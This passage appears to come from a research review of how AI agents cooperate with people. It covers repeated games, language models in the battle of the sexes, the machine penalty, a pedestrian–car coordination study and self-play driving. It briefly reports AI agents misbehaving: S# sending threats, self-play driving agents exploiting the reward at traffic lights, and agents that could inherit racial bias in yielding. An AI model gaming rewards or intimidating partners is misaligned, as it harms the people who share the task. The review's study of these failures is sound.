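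2. It sets aside experts whose potential is below its current aspiration α, the payoff per round that it treats as achievable.
3. Among the rest, it looks for experts whose plans fit the partner's latest proposal. If there are none, it ignores the proposal.
4. It picks one of the remaining experts with a rule that looks for a satisfactory choice instead of the best possible one, and follows that expert for m rounds.
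5. It updates its aspiration to λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R, where R is the average payoff in those rounds and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the aspiration changes. Then it returns to step 2.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, for example, an agent with an aspiration of 9 considers only experts that might exploit its partner, because mutual cooperation gives it only 8. If the partner responds by defecting and both get 5, then with λᵐ equal to 0.8 the aspiration falls to 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2, and after another such period to 7.56. Experts that aim for mutual cooperation then qualify again. Once both players cooperate, the agent gets 8 per round, which is above its aspiration, so it has little reason to switch. Crandall and colleagues observed a similar pattern in Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to yield but both do badly if neither does. When S++ played a copy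 of itself, it first tried to bully its partner, then moved to fair strategies when this failed.

S++ learned to cooperate with copies of itself but not with people. In an initial study of four games, each lasting at least 50 rounds, S++ and its human partners reached the cooperative outcome in less than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently either.

S# uses "cheap talk", meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. At the start of each round, both players can choose messages from a fixed list. Each expert in S# has its own rules for which messages to send, so S#'s proposals match what it is about to do. Like the Diplomacy agent Cicero, S# starts with a plan and then chooses messages to express it, but it takes them from the list and follows the same expert for several rounds.

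In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games, including Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, through a computer that hid whether their partner was a person or S#. Without messages, neither pairs of people nor people paired with S# cooperated often. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation for both kinds of pair. Participants rated S#'s intentions about as clear as those of human partners, and many could not tell which they had played with. S# sent significantly more threats and expressions of hate than people did, and less praise.

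Two copies of S# cooperated more reliably than two people did. Crandall and colleagues give two reasons. Many people broke off well-established cooperation, which almost always reduced their own payoffs, and many did not do what they had said they would. The researchers estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had been as loyal and honest. This assumes that the rest of their play would have stayed the same, but people who could rely on each other might also have made different proposals.

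The study's measure of success assumes an answer to the question the two companies disagreed about. The researchers count a round as cooperative if the players follow the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains over what each could guarantee alone. In the companies' bargain, this means switching evenly between plans A and B. A pair that agreed on equal shares in every round would count as cooperating in only half of them. The choice of measure matters less in symmetrical games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where the common principles of fairness mostly lead to the same outcome.

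### Language models and taking turns

Language models can propose plans in ordinary language, but they don't necessarily coordinate well. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models (GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models) play ten rounds of each game. Each prompt gave the rules in words and a record of earlier rounds. The games came from six families, and a player's score was its earnings as a share of the most it could have earned.

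GPT-4 did best overall. It scored 0.99 in games where both players want the same outcome and 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family, but only 0.80 in the family that includes the battle of the sexes.

GPT-4 scored well in the prisoner's dilemma, but not by cooperating. When another player defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. The game had a known length of ten rounds, so defecting was a defensible way to maximise its own score. But it would make GPT-4 a poor partner for a person who defected once by mistake. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began to cooperate again.

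GPT-4 played the battle of the sexes with a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option, so the pair coordinated in only half the rounds. Each time they did, GPT-4 earned 10 points and its partner 7, for totals of 50 and 35 over ten rounds. If GPT-4 had taken turns, both would have earned 85, so its strategy was worse even for its own score.

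Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 could predict what the other player would do but did not act on the prediction. They therefore tried "social chain of thought" prompting, in which the model predicts the other player's next move before choosing its own, and GPT-4 became better at coordinating. The extra step takes time, which does no harm in a game where everyone waits but would matter in faster interactions.

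The researchers then had people play both games with GPT-4, with and without the prompt. With the prompt, people and the model coordinated more successfully and cooperated more often, and more participants believed they were playing with a person. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model's better choices and how much from people being kinder to a partner they thought was human.

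These models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones vary a good deal. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), models played a repeated battle of the sexes with each other. By the end, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Because the models played only each other, the results don't show whether Claude 3.5 would take turns in a way that a person would accept.

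### Why people exploit a cooperative machine

S# cooperated with people who didn't know it was a machine. When people do know, they tend to cooperate less than they would with a person. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* calls this gap the machine penalty. According to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, earlier experiments found that people are also more likely to lie to a machine or cheat it.

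Either of Baumann's two motives for defecting, fear or greed, could explain this. A developer can help by making the agent more reliably cooperative if the cause is fear, but doing so may make matters worse if the cause is greed.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments in which participants played four standard social dilemmas and a new game about returning favours, with either a person or an AI agent. Participants trusted the AI agent to cooperate but were less willing to cooperate with it than with a person, which suggests greed. Bicchieri's account of norms offers one way to understand this. People seem to have the empirical expectation that the AI agent will cooperate, but may lack the normative expectation, because they don't think a machine can hold them to any obligation.

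This attitude varies between countries. In two economic games, people in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, but people in Japan treated both alike. The same agent could therefore be exploited more in one country than in another.

People may also defect on a machine because they think nobody gets hurt. Suppose a person playing the prisoner's dilemma expects her partner to cooperate, and values each of her partner's points at w times one of her own. Cooperating is worth 8 + 8w to her and defecting is worth 10, so she will cooperate if w is at least 0.25. If the partner is a machine whose points go to no one, she has no reason to count them, so she may defect even if she cares a good deal about people.

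von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, tested whether this matters. They reviewed more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines and found that researchers handled the machine's earnings in very different ways, and also told participants different things about them. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, participants were considerably more generous and more inclined to reciprocate when they knew that a person would receive the machine's earnings than when they knew that nobody would. If they were told nothing about the earnings, they showed only weak concern for the machine. Some of the machine penalty in other studies may therefore reflect a reasonable belief that the points are worthless to the machine. An agent that negotiates for a customer or a company is in a different position, since somebody does lose when people exploit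 it.

People's cooperation also depends on how the agent behaves. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) tested language-model agents with selfish, cooperative or fair personas in an experiment with 1,152 participants. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation from people as other people did. The fair agents sometimes broke promises to cooperate, as the human participants did, but still established cooperation as a norm. This result gives developers a reason not to make an agent as obliging as possible. It does not show that breaking promises helps, because the personas differed in other ways too.

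### When other people may be using AI

AI can affect cooperation even when all the players are people. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, studied people who could not use AI but sometimes knew that others in their group could consult it before deciding.

The study used a public goods game and a weakest-link game. In a public goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a shared fund that benefits everyone. If the fund is doubled and split equally among four players, each euro contributed returns 50 cents to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses 50 cents. In a weakest-link game, the result depends on the player who makes the least effort, so any effort beyond that player's is wasted.

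Merely knowing that others might use AI reduced people's contributions in the first game and their effort in the second. Participants also felt more distant from group members who might use it. They expected those members to contribute less and thought a smaller contribution was appropriate.

However, about the same share of people as before were willing to cooperate if others did. Suppose someone always contributes as much as she expects from the others. If her expectation falls from 8 euros to 6, so does her contribution, although she is still following the same rule. If the others think like her, the group will give less even if nobody has become more selfish or taken advice from AI.

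In contrast, a *PNAS Nexus* study reported by the psychology news site PsyPost found that people who were unsure whether a program was making decisions behaved normally, and often secretly relied on one themselves. Participants in Atella-Suri and Kube's experiment did not have that option, which may have made the AI users seem more like outsiders. Together, the results suggest that uncertainty about AI does not always reduce cooperation.

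### Why an exact copy may not get human treatment

An agent that copied human behaviour exactly could still get less cooperation than a person would. Behaviour cloning from games between people reproduces how people act when they believe their partner is human, but it doesn't determine how a person will act towards the copy.

In an invented example, people who play with each other cooperate 90% of the time after the other player cooperates and 30% of the time after a defection. If x is the share of rounds in which each player cooperates in the long run, then x = 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x), which gives 75%. An agent now copies this rule perfectly. Its human partners know that it is a machine, and return its cooperation only 70% of the time, while still cooperating 30% of the time after it defects. If h is the human rate of cooperation and a is the agent's, then

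h = 0.3 + 0.4a and a = 0.3 + 0.6h.

The solution is about 55% for the people and 63% for the agent. The agent follows the same rule as the people it copied, but it cooperates less than they did because it is responding to worse treatment.

Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) compared how people played a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end against other people and against algorithms that either mimicked people or maximised profit. People's cooperation depended on both the type of opponent and its strategy. A theoretical threshold for when cooperation should occur, similar in purpose to the value of 0.4 for δ above, predicted people's choices better when the opponent was a profit-maximising algorithm.

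This is also a problem for training and testing agents with human proxies. A proxy that learned only from games between people would cooperate with the agent as often as people cooperate with each other. In the example, a developer who tested the agent with such a proxy would expect 75% cooperation and find 55% after release. To avoid this, she would need records of people playing with a partner they know is a machine, under the same conditions in which they will use the agent, including what they are told about who receives its earnings.

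## A pedestrian and a car at a crossing: turning unwritten norms into explicit rules

Players in repeated money games can think between rounds, but a pedestrian and a driver approaching the same crossing have only a few seconds, and either can speed up or slow down at any moment. Traffic law settles some of these encounters. In many others, people work out who goes first from each other's movements. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, a study from Tsinghua University, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the unwritten rules people follow, express them as numbers and give them to AI agents.

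### A crossing reduced to two speeds

The researchers built a computer game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car. Their paths are straight and cross at right angles, and the players can only speed up, slow down or keep going. In the standard starting position, the pedestrian is 15 metres from the crossing point and moving at 1.5 metres per second. The car is 30 metres away and moving at 3 metres per second. If neither player changes speed, they arrive at the same time and collide.

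Each player starts a trial with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 are gone. The first to get across earns another 50. If they collide, these points don't count, and the car's player gets −100 and the pedestrian's player gets −150. This scoring makes the game mixed-motive, because both players want to avoid a collision but each wants to go first.

The players can solve this with little loss of points. If the pedestrian accelerates for one second to the maximum speed of 3 metres per second and the car keeps its speed, the pedestrian gets across after about six seconds. The pedestrian's player earns about 83 points and the car's player keeps all 50, for a joint score of 133. The joint score is the same if the car accelerates and the pedestrian keeps going. It is hard for the players to choose between these two solutions in time without talking.

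Yang and colleagues recruited 96 adults, who played in groups of three. In each trial, two of the three played each other and the third played a simple program, and nobody knew which partner they had. This was meant to stop players from learning a particular partner's habits or returning favours. The 32 groups each played 108 trials, which produced 3,456 trials between two people.

The researchers then sorted these trials by joint score. If there is no collision, the joint score is 150 minus whatever the two players spent on changing speed, so it lies between 50 and 150. They divided this range into three equal bands and split each band by who crossed first, with collisions as a seventh group. Each band had a typical pattern:

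| Joint score | What typically happened |
|---|---|
| Top third | One player kept a constant speed while the other accelerated through |
| Middle third | Both accelerated, then one braked |
| Bottom third | Both accelerated and then both braked before one crossed |
| Collision | Neither gave way |

### Three principles and their measures

Yang and colleagues looked for features that distinguished the better trials from the worse ones, and settled on three.

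They call the first outcome predictability. They trained a neural network on the recorded games to estimate, from the last second of movement, how likely each of three outcomes was: the pedestrian crosses first, the car crosses first, or they collide. The uncertainty at that moment is the entropy of the three probabilities,

h = −Σ p log₂ p.

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of about 0.57 bits, and an even split gives the maximum of about 1.58 bits. Entropy fell early in the best trials but stayed high until late in those that ended in collisions. The researchers also added up the entropy over time and chose 5.27 as the threshold between the best trials and the rest. A trial that stayed at maximum entropy would pass it after about 3.3 seconds.

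The second principle, value alignment, uses social value orientation, a concept from psychology that expresses as an angle how much weight a person gives to someone else's payoff compared with their own. At 0° they care only about themselves, at 45° they weigh both equally, and at 90° they care only about the other person. In the best trials, the two players' angles quickly reached a sum of about 90°, such as 20° and 70°. A lower sum means both are pushing ahead, and a higher one means both are holding back.

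Yang and colleagues calculated the angle from the players' movements, as

θ = arctan(r_other / r_self).

Here r_other is the exponential of the other player's average speed so far. r_self is the exponential of the player's own average speed so far plus d, the amount by which their current speed exceeds the human average. The formula doubles the pedestrian's speeds to make them comparable with the car's.

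If two players have had the same average speed so far, and one has a d of 1 and the other a d of −1, their angles are about 20° and 70°, which add up to 90°. If both have a d of 1, the sum is only 40°. If both are moving at exactly the average speed, each has an angle of 45° and the sum is again 90°, even though they may be about to collide. The past speeds cancel out, and the sum is 90° whenever the two values of d add up to zero. The sum therefore shows whether the pair as a whole is moving faster or slower than usual, not how much either player cares about the other's score.

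The third principle, advantage awareness, is that the better-placed player should go first. Some trials started with the pedestrian closer and the car further away, or with the pedestrian moving faster than usual, and others favoured the car in the same ways. The player with the advantage usually crossed first. When neither had an advantage, the car tended to go first, which the researchers attribute to its smaller penalty for a collision.

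### Language models with recorded partners

The researchers tested five language models, all small or fast versions. Even these are too slow to play such a game live, so the researchers picked 6,924 recorded moments when a person accelerated, braked or kept a steady speed. The model took over that player for two seconds, choosing a target speed every half second, while the other player followed the recorded path. The network that predicts outcomes then estimated the risk of a collision and the chance that the model's player would cross first.

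Each model played with four prompts. The plain prompt described the game and the scoring. The second used social chain of thought, the prompt that had helped GPT-4 coordinate in the battle of the sexes by having it predict its partner's next move first. The third told the model to fear a collision more than it wanted to get across. The fourth explained the three principles. These are the results with the first and last prompts, compared with what people had done at the same moments:

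| Model | Plain prompt | Three principles |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Llama-4-Maverick | Higher collision risk, no more likely to go first | Lower collision risk, about as likely to go first |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | Higher collision risk, more likely to go first | Similar collision risk, more likely to go first |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Lower collision risk, less likely to go first | Lower collision risk, smallest loss in going first of any prompt |

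Social chain of thought hardly changed the models' choices. The risk-averse prompt reduced collisions, but the models then gave way more than people do.

The comparison favours the three principles in ways that have little to do with norms. Only the prompt containing them included running values for entropy and social value orientation, so the models had more information as well as different instructions. The entropy values came from the same network later used to evaluate the results. The prompt also stated whether the model's starting position was good enough to justify accelerating.

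The prompts printed in the study's supplement also appear to contain a mistake. The scoring rule deducts 5.6 points for speeding up the car by 1 metre per second, but the prompts give the penalty as 22. The higher figure would favour keeping the car's speed constant. DeepSeek did so in 66.5% of its decisions with the plain prompt, compared with 43.6% with the three principles. All four prompts contain the same figure, so it can't by itself explain the differences in their results, but it may have made the plain prompt look worse than it should.

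### Playing with people in real time

For a live test, Yang and colleagues trained four small networks, one for each prompt, to copy DeepSeek's decisions. These networks are fast enough to play in real time. They receive only positions, speeds and timing, not the entropy or social value orientation figures, so any benefit from the principles has to come from the decisions they copied.

The researchers recruited 24 new people, who each played 72 trials, 18 with each agent. Participants believed the pairings worked as in the first experiment, but they played an AI agent every time, and none suspected it.

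The agent based on the three principles achieved nearly four times the joint score of the one based on the plain prompt, and 43% more than pairs of people had achieved in the first experiment. The study gives most of these results as ratios. Together with its list of individual scores, they imply roughly these averages per trial:

| Who played with the person | That player's score | The person's score | Joint score |
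|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, plain prompt | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Agent, social chain of thought | 47 | 32 | 79 |
| Agent, risk-averse prompt | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Agent, three principles | 51 | 68 | 119 |
| Another person | 42 | 42 | 83 |

People gained more from the three principles than the agent did. They averaged 68 points with this agent, compared with about 42 for people playing each other.

The risk-averse agent also beat the human pairs, by about 28%. Telling the model to be risk-averse about collisions was therefore enough to achieve most of the improvement over people. The three principles added another 12%, mainly by improving the person's score.

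Collisions probably account for much of the gap between people and the better agents, because the pair loses 250 points in each one. If pairs of people averaged 120 points in trials without a collision, colliding in one trial out of ten would lower their average to 83. An agent with a joint score of 119 would then have hardly ever collided, but it wouldn't necessarily be better than people at anything else.

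The human reference is also a weak comparison. It comes from different people in an earlier experiment, whose pay depended on how they ranked against other participants, with the highest-ranked earning twice as much as the lowest. Being paid by rank gave them no reason to care about a partner's points, so joint score measures something they were not trying to maximise. The comparison between the four agents is more reliable because the same 24 people played with all of them. But all four agents are small networks that imitate DeepSeek, and none of the five language models played a person live.

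### Imitation and the value of each principle

Yang and colleagues also trained four agents to imitate people, using behaviour cloning. One learned only from the trials with the best joint scores, two from wider selections, and one from all trials. They then paired these agents with each other and with the four from the live test, for 1,000 games per pairing in each role. None of the imitators matched the agent based on the three principles. Of the four imitators, the one trained only on the best trials did worst, probably because its training data had no examples of people recovering from a bad start. The behaviour-cloned agents in Overcooked got stuck for a similar reason.

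The researchers conclude that an agent can't learn the logic of human coordination by imitating recorded movements. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that one kind of clone didn't learn it from this data. Cloning is also a weak baseline, since in several other games agents did better by training with a clone than by copying one.

Another experiment comes closer to that method. Two agents started from a human clone and improved by reinforcement learning with a pool of frozen partners, which included human clones. The first agent was rewarded only for the task, and it scored well but its partners did not. The second was also penalized for high entropy and for angles that didn't add up to 90°. It had the best individual and joint scores of all ten agents in the tournament.

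This is weaker support for the principles than it looks, because the second agent's reward differed in other ways too. It included a bonus for raising the partner's expected score, doubled the penalty for the risk of a collision, and had no separate term for advantage awareness. An agent rewarded for avoiding collisions and helping its partner might have done just as well without the other two principles.

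The researchers tested the principles one at a time and in combination. With recorded partners, each one lowered the estimated collision risk, and all three together lowered it most. Advantage awareness helped least, and in some combinations it added no measurable benefit. It mattered much more when an agent played a copy of itself, because two identical agents need some difference between them to decide who goes first, and their starting positions provide one. The researchers did not test the principles separately with people, so it is unclear which of them helped in the live games.

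### Whether these rules are social norms

Bicchieri defines social norms partly by what people expect of each other, but Yang and colleagues inferred their "norms" from which trials scored well. They did not measure expectations or disapproval, or ask participants how a player should behave or whether a partner had behaved badly.

Sorting the trials by joint score also made some of the findings likely from the start. A pair gets a high joint score by avoiding collisions and changing speed as little as possible. If one player keeps a steady speed and the other accelerates through, anyone watching can soon tell who will cross first, so it is unsurprising that the best trials were predictable. The principle describes efficient play in this game, which is useful for an agent but isn't evidence that people regard unpredictability as wrong.

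Letting the better-placed player go first is closer to a convention in Lewis's sense. Each player benefits from following it if the other does, and the opposite rule could also prevent collisions, although less efficiently. To show that it was also a norm, researchers would need evidence that people resent a badly placed partner who pushes ahead.

Under its rule about penalties, the three-principles prompt told the model to be more assertive as the car and more willing to yield as the pedestrian, because the car's player loses less in a collision. On a real street, this rule would give priority to the person who is less likely to get hurt. Many traffic codes instead give pedestrians priority at marked crossings, and a driver who goes first by relying on pedestrians' fear may be breaking both the law and a norm, even if everyone gets across efficiently.

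### Learning from a little human driving

Another approach leaves the norms unstated and keeps the agent's behaviour close to that of human drivers. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) applied human-regularised learning, which had worked in Hanabi and Diplomacy, to simulated cars. They first trained a model to imitate human drivers from 30 minutes of recordings. Then they trained agents by self-play in 200 traffic scenes, with a reward for reaching a destination and a small penalty for departing from the imitation model's behaviour.

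They tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes. In one test, copies of the agent drove every vehicle. In the other, the agent drove one vehicle and the rest repeated their recorded movements:

| Agent | Collisions with copies | Collisions with recorded drivers | Reached destination among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human clone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44% |
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67% |
| Self-play kept close to the clone | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76% |

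As in the other games, the self-play agent did much worse with human movements than with copies of itself. The penalty roughly halved its collisions with recorded drivers, so that it collided about as often as the clone but reached its destination far more often. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that it also kept a greater distance from other vehicles and anticipated them better.

These collision rates are far too high for a real road, partly because the researchers could train on so few scenes. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with a faster simulator and the equivalent of about 63 years of driving. Among recorded road users, an agent trained by ordinary self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. Using 30 minutes of human driving data to keep the agent's behavior close to people's reduced this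 to 0.7%, and using three hours reduced it to 0.6%. The share of collisions severe enough to carry a substantial risk of serious injury also fell, from 23.3% to 2.0%.

The agent also left longer gaps, cut in less, yielded at intersections and took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene instead of 3.8. Nobody had defined these habits for it. However, the agent trained on 30 minutes of driving left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the agents that were kept close to human driving still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases.

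More human data did not necessarily make an agent safer. A model trained mainly to imitate 52 days of driving moved the most like a human of the models compared, but it caused more than twice as many collisions as the agents that combined self-play with a little human data. In the Tsinghua result, an agent also did better by combining some knowledge of human behaviour with another goal than by copying people outright.

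Unlike the Tsinghua live test, the driving studies had no human participants, which is a weakness. A recorded driver won't brake for an agent that pulls out, or speed up when the agent hesitates. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that only driving among real people could show whether their agents are compatible with them. The 2026 study added simulated drivers that adjust their speed to the car in front, but these follow a simple formula.

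Recorded driving may also be a poor guide to how an agent should behave. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites research in which Black pedestrians waited about 30% longer than White pedestrians for drivers to let them cross. An agent that stays close to human driving could learn to discriminate in the same way if its data revealed pedestrians' race. The same problem arises with larger models of human driving, such as the one *SPACeR* (2025) uses to guide self-play.

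Leaving out human data altogether creates a different problem. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained agents by self-play on a map of a real city and examined which traffic rules they learned without being shown any human driving. The agents found a way to exploit the reward at traffic lights, and they had no incentive to stop at stop signs. An agent rewarded only for safe and rapid progress gains nothing by stopping when the road is clear, because stopping takes time and prevents no collision, but other road users still expect it to stop.

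### How people respond to driverless cars

Pedestrians may treat a driverless car differently from a human driver. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) reports that when someone had to act to avoid a crash, the pedestrian gave way in 46% of cases with automated vehicles and 37% with human-driven ones. The researchers suggest that people are more careful around automated vehicles because they don't know how the vehicles will react.

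People can also become bolder once they are confident that the car will stop. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports an experiment in which 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a real autonomous vehicle. The researchers fitted a game of Chicken to the results, in which a pedestrian weighs how bad a crash would be against the time lost by waiting. In the best fit, pedestrians treated a crash as only as bad as a 3-second wait, so they evidently did not expect to be hit. A human operator could stop the car, and did in three emergencies. The pedestrians involved said that they had been testing the operator and would have been less aggressive otherwise.

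A car that always gives way is safe in any single encounter, but people learn that they can step out in front of it. The Tsinghua live test can't show whether its agent would have this problem, because the participants didn't know they were playing an AI.

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, face a similar choice between caution and assertiveness. Investor.bg's *Автономните коли на Waymo придобиват вредните навици на такситата от Ню Йорк*, a Bulgarian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes how Waymo, the leading US operator, changed its approach in San Francisco, where its cars had a reputation as the politest on the road. A Waymo product manager said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the company had needed to make them more confident in order to expand. Passengers and other drivers noticed faster starts and more aggressive lane changes, and police in San Bruno,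 California, stopped one car for an illegal U-turn. These anecdotes are not enough to establish whether the cars became better at cooperating or just made others wait more often.

*Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, found that Waymo's cars were in crashes 68% less often per mile than human drivers. Mass Transit's *Waymo, meet Pittsburgh* (2026) gives Waymo's own figure of 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Both comparisons include reckless human drivers. Erick Guerra, a transport researcher quoted in the Mass Transit article, argues that a fairer comparison would be with professional drivers in new cars.

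However, a car can avoid crashes and still be difficult to share a road with. Domonoske describes calling a Waymo in Los Angeles that got in the way of construction workers trying to move a large truck through an intersection. Videos mentioned in CBS News' *Waymo riders defend robotaxis as new incidents raise safety questions in Dallas* show the company's cars stopped in oncoming traffic and near train tracks. Waymo called these stops controlled. A car stopped in the wrong place may be as much of a problem for other road users as an aggressive one, and neither appears in crash figures unless there is a collision.

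There is much less evidence about local driving customs. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company, which now operates in 15 American cities, keeps running into situations for which its cars have no set response. The worries about Pittsburgh mostly concern its tunnels, hills and confusing streets. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) may help with unfamiliar streets. It adapts a driving agent to a new city by self-play on the city's map, without recordings of local drivers.

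But a map doesn't show local driving customs. Suppose drivers in one city usually let the first oncoming car turn left when the light goes green, while drivers elsewhere consider this dangerous. Self-play on a map of the city gives the agent no reason to learn the custom, so the agent may block a driver who expects to be let through. A short recording of local traffic might be enough to teach it the custom, given how much 30 minutes of driving changed the simulated cars, but none of these studies tested this.

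## Groups with norms of their own: learning from what others punish

A driving agent that doesn't know a city's customs has the same problem as a newcomer to any group. Several norms might work equally well, so the newcomer can't tell from the task reward which one the group has adopted. It can learn something about the norm from how members behave, and more from what they punish.

### Using a few observed actions to pick a convention

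*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) studies an agent that trains in a simulator and then joins a group with a settled convention. Self-play may teach the agent to drive on the left when the group drives on the right. Behaviour cloning would teach it the correct side, but it can't learn to drive from only a handful of recorded actions.

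Their method trains the agent with simulated partners. Each of them maximises its average reward in the game plus λ times the sum of the log-probabilities that its policy gives to the observed actions, where λ sets the weight of the observations.

In an invented example, the data are 20 actions by drivers who keep right. For a policy that keeps right and gives each of these actions a probability of 0.95, the log-probabilities sum to about −1. For one that keeps left and gives each a probability of 0.05, they sum to about −60. The agent learns to drive through self-play, but both policies earn the same reward there, so it needs the observations to choose between them.

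Lerer and Peysakhovich analyze a simpler version of the method, in which two players take turns switching to the best response to each other's current policy. The convention the players reach depends on where they start. The researchers prove that replacing part of the starting policy with the observed actions never makes the group's convention harder to reach, and that at least one possible observation makes it easier.

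The proof requires that the process always converges and that the game has strategic complements, meaning that when one player's policy moves closer to a convention, the other's best response doesn't move away from it. The corridor is an example, because the more reliably one walker keeps right, the more the other gains by keeping right too.

The proof doesn't cover the neural networks used in the experiments. The agents in the experiments also kept imitating the data throughout training, which can in theory create new stable outcomes. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If one of them has to choose A, the other four can still settle on B. Reducing λ to zero during training would avoid this, but a fixed λ worked well enough in practice.

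The researchers tested the method in three games:

- In a traffic game, ten agents cross a grid to reach their goals and lose points for collisions. Over 20 training runs, self-play produced some groups that drove on the left and others that drove on the right. Just 20 observed actions, two from each member of the group, were enough for a newcomer to learn the correct side and score almost as well as agents that had trained together.
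- In a language game, a speaker uses one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark. A speaker could learn the group's code by cloning alone. A listener also has to find its way to the landmark, and cloning failed badly at this, while the combined method did well with relatively few observations.
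- In a stag hunt, each of two players can pick plants for 1 point each or try to catch a stag, which gives both players 5 points if they reach it at the same moment. Self-play never learned to hunt. With a moderate number of observations from a pair of hunters, the combined method often did.

In the stag hunt, observations can lead an agent to a convention that self-play would miss. If catching a stag takes as long as picking one plant, hunting is worthwhile only when the partner joins in more than 20% of the time. An untrained partner rarely does, so in self-play both agents give up hunting early. To create agents that hunt, Lerer and Peysakhovich had to set the reward for plants to zero.

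The groups consisted of trained agents, not people, and all the agents followed one stable convention. A crowd in which 60% keep right and 40% keep left would violate the assumption of a single convention. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) also notes that the method relies on data that pairs each action with the situation that led to it. A camera, for example, can record that a driver braked, but not always what the driver had seen.

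### What punishment adds

In these games, nobody gains by breaking the convention, so the group doesn't need to punish anyone. But norms often require people to give something up, and some, such as the rule against staring at strangers, can be hard to see in records of behaviour.

Work on reputation shows how much a newcomer can learn from other people's judgements. *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026) simulates a population whose members decide whether to help each other while others watch and judge them. A norm specifies whether an observer should think well or badly of someone in each of four cases: helping or refusing to help a person with a good reputation, and helping or refusing to help a person with a bad one. There are therefore 2⁴ = 16 possible norms.

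Under a norm called image scoring, helping is always good and refusing is always bad. Stern judging differs only when the person asking for help has a bad reputation, in which case refusing is good and helping is bad. A newcomer therefore can't tell the two norms apart if everyone in the group has a good reputation. There are 16 possible norms of this kind, because each one judges four cases as good or bad (helping or refusing someone with a good reputation, and helping or refusing someone with a bad one). If observers never make mistakes, one judgement in each case is enough to identify the norm, because each halves the number of remaining possibilities. More judgements of the same case don't narrow it further, so a thousand judgements of people who helped someone with a good reputation would still leave eight possible norms.

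### Agents that punish what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn from punishments between any members of the group. The paper compares this to a shared database of drivers honking at each other, which could help self-driving cars adapt to the customs of different cities.

In one of the two games, 16 agents eat and plant red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting only one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to others. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and can turn grey again when it eats,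 which makes free-riders easy to spot.

Any agent can "zap" another at close range. The first zap freezes the target for 25 timesteps. A second zap soon afterwards deducts 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for 25 timesteps.

Each agent has a classifier, a network that looks at the scene and estimates the probability p that an agent in range is about to be zapped. It learns from every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another, and treats a decision not to zap as approval. Its loss on each occasion is −log p if the zap happened and −log(1 − p) if it did not. The agent then receives an extra reward that depends on whether its own punishments match this estimate:

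| Agent's action | p is at least 0.5 | p is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zap | +α | −β |
| Don't zap | 0 | 0 |

In the main experiments, β was twice α, so an agent lost more reward for a punishment the group would not have given than it gained for a fitting one. The agent gets no extra reward for obeying the norm. It learns to obey because being zapped lowers its reward.

At first, agents zap each other roughly at random. If they happen to zap grey agents or planters of one colour slightly more often, the classifiers learn the pattern and the extra reward strengthens it. Over 20 training runs, groups of these agents came closer to planting a single colour than ordinary learning agents did and earned more in total. They did not zap more often in this game, so the improvement came from whom they zapped. In the second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean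 up, these groups also earned more, but they zapped more often as well.

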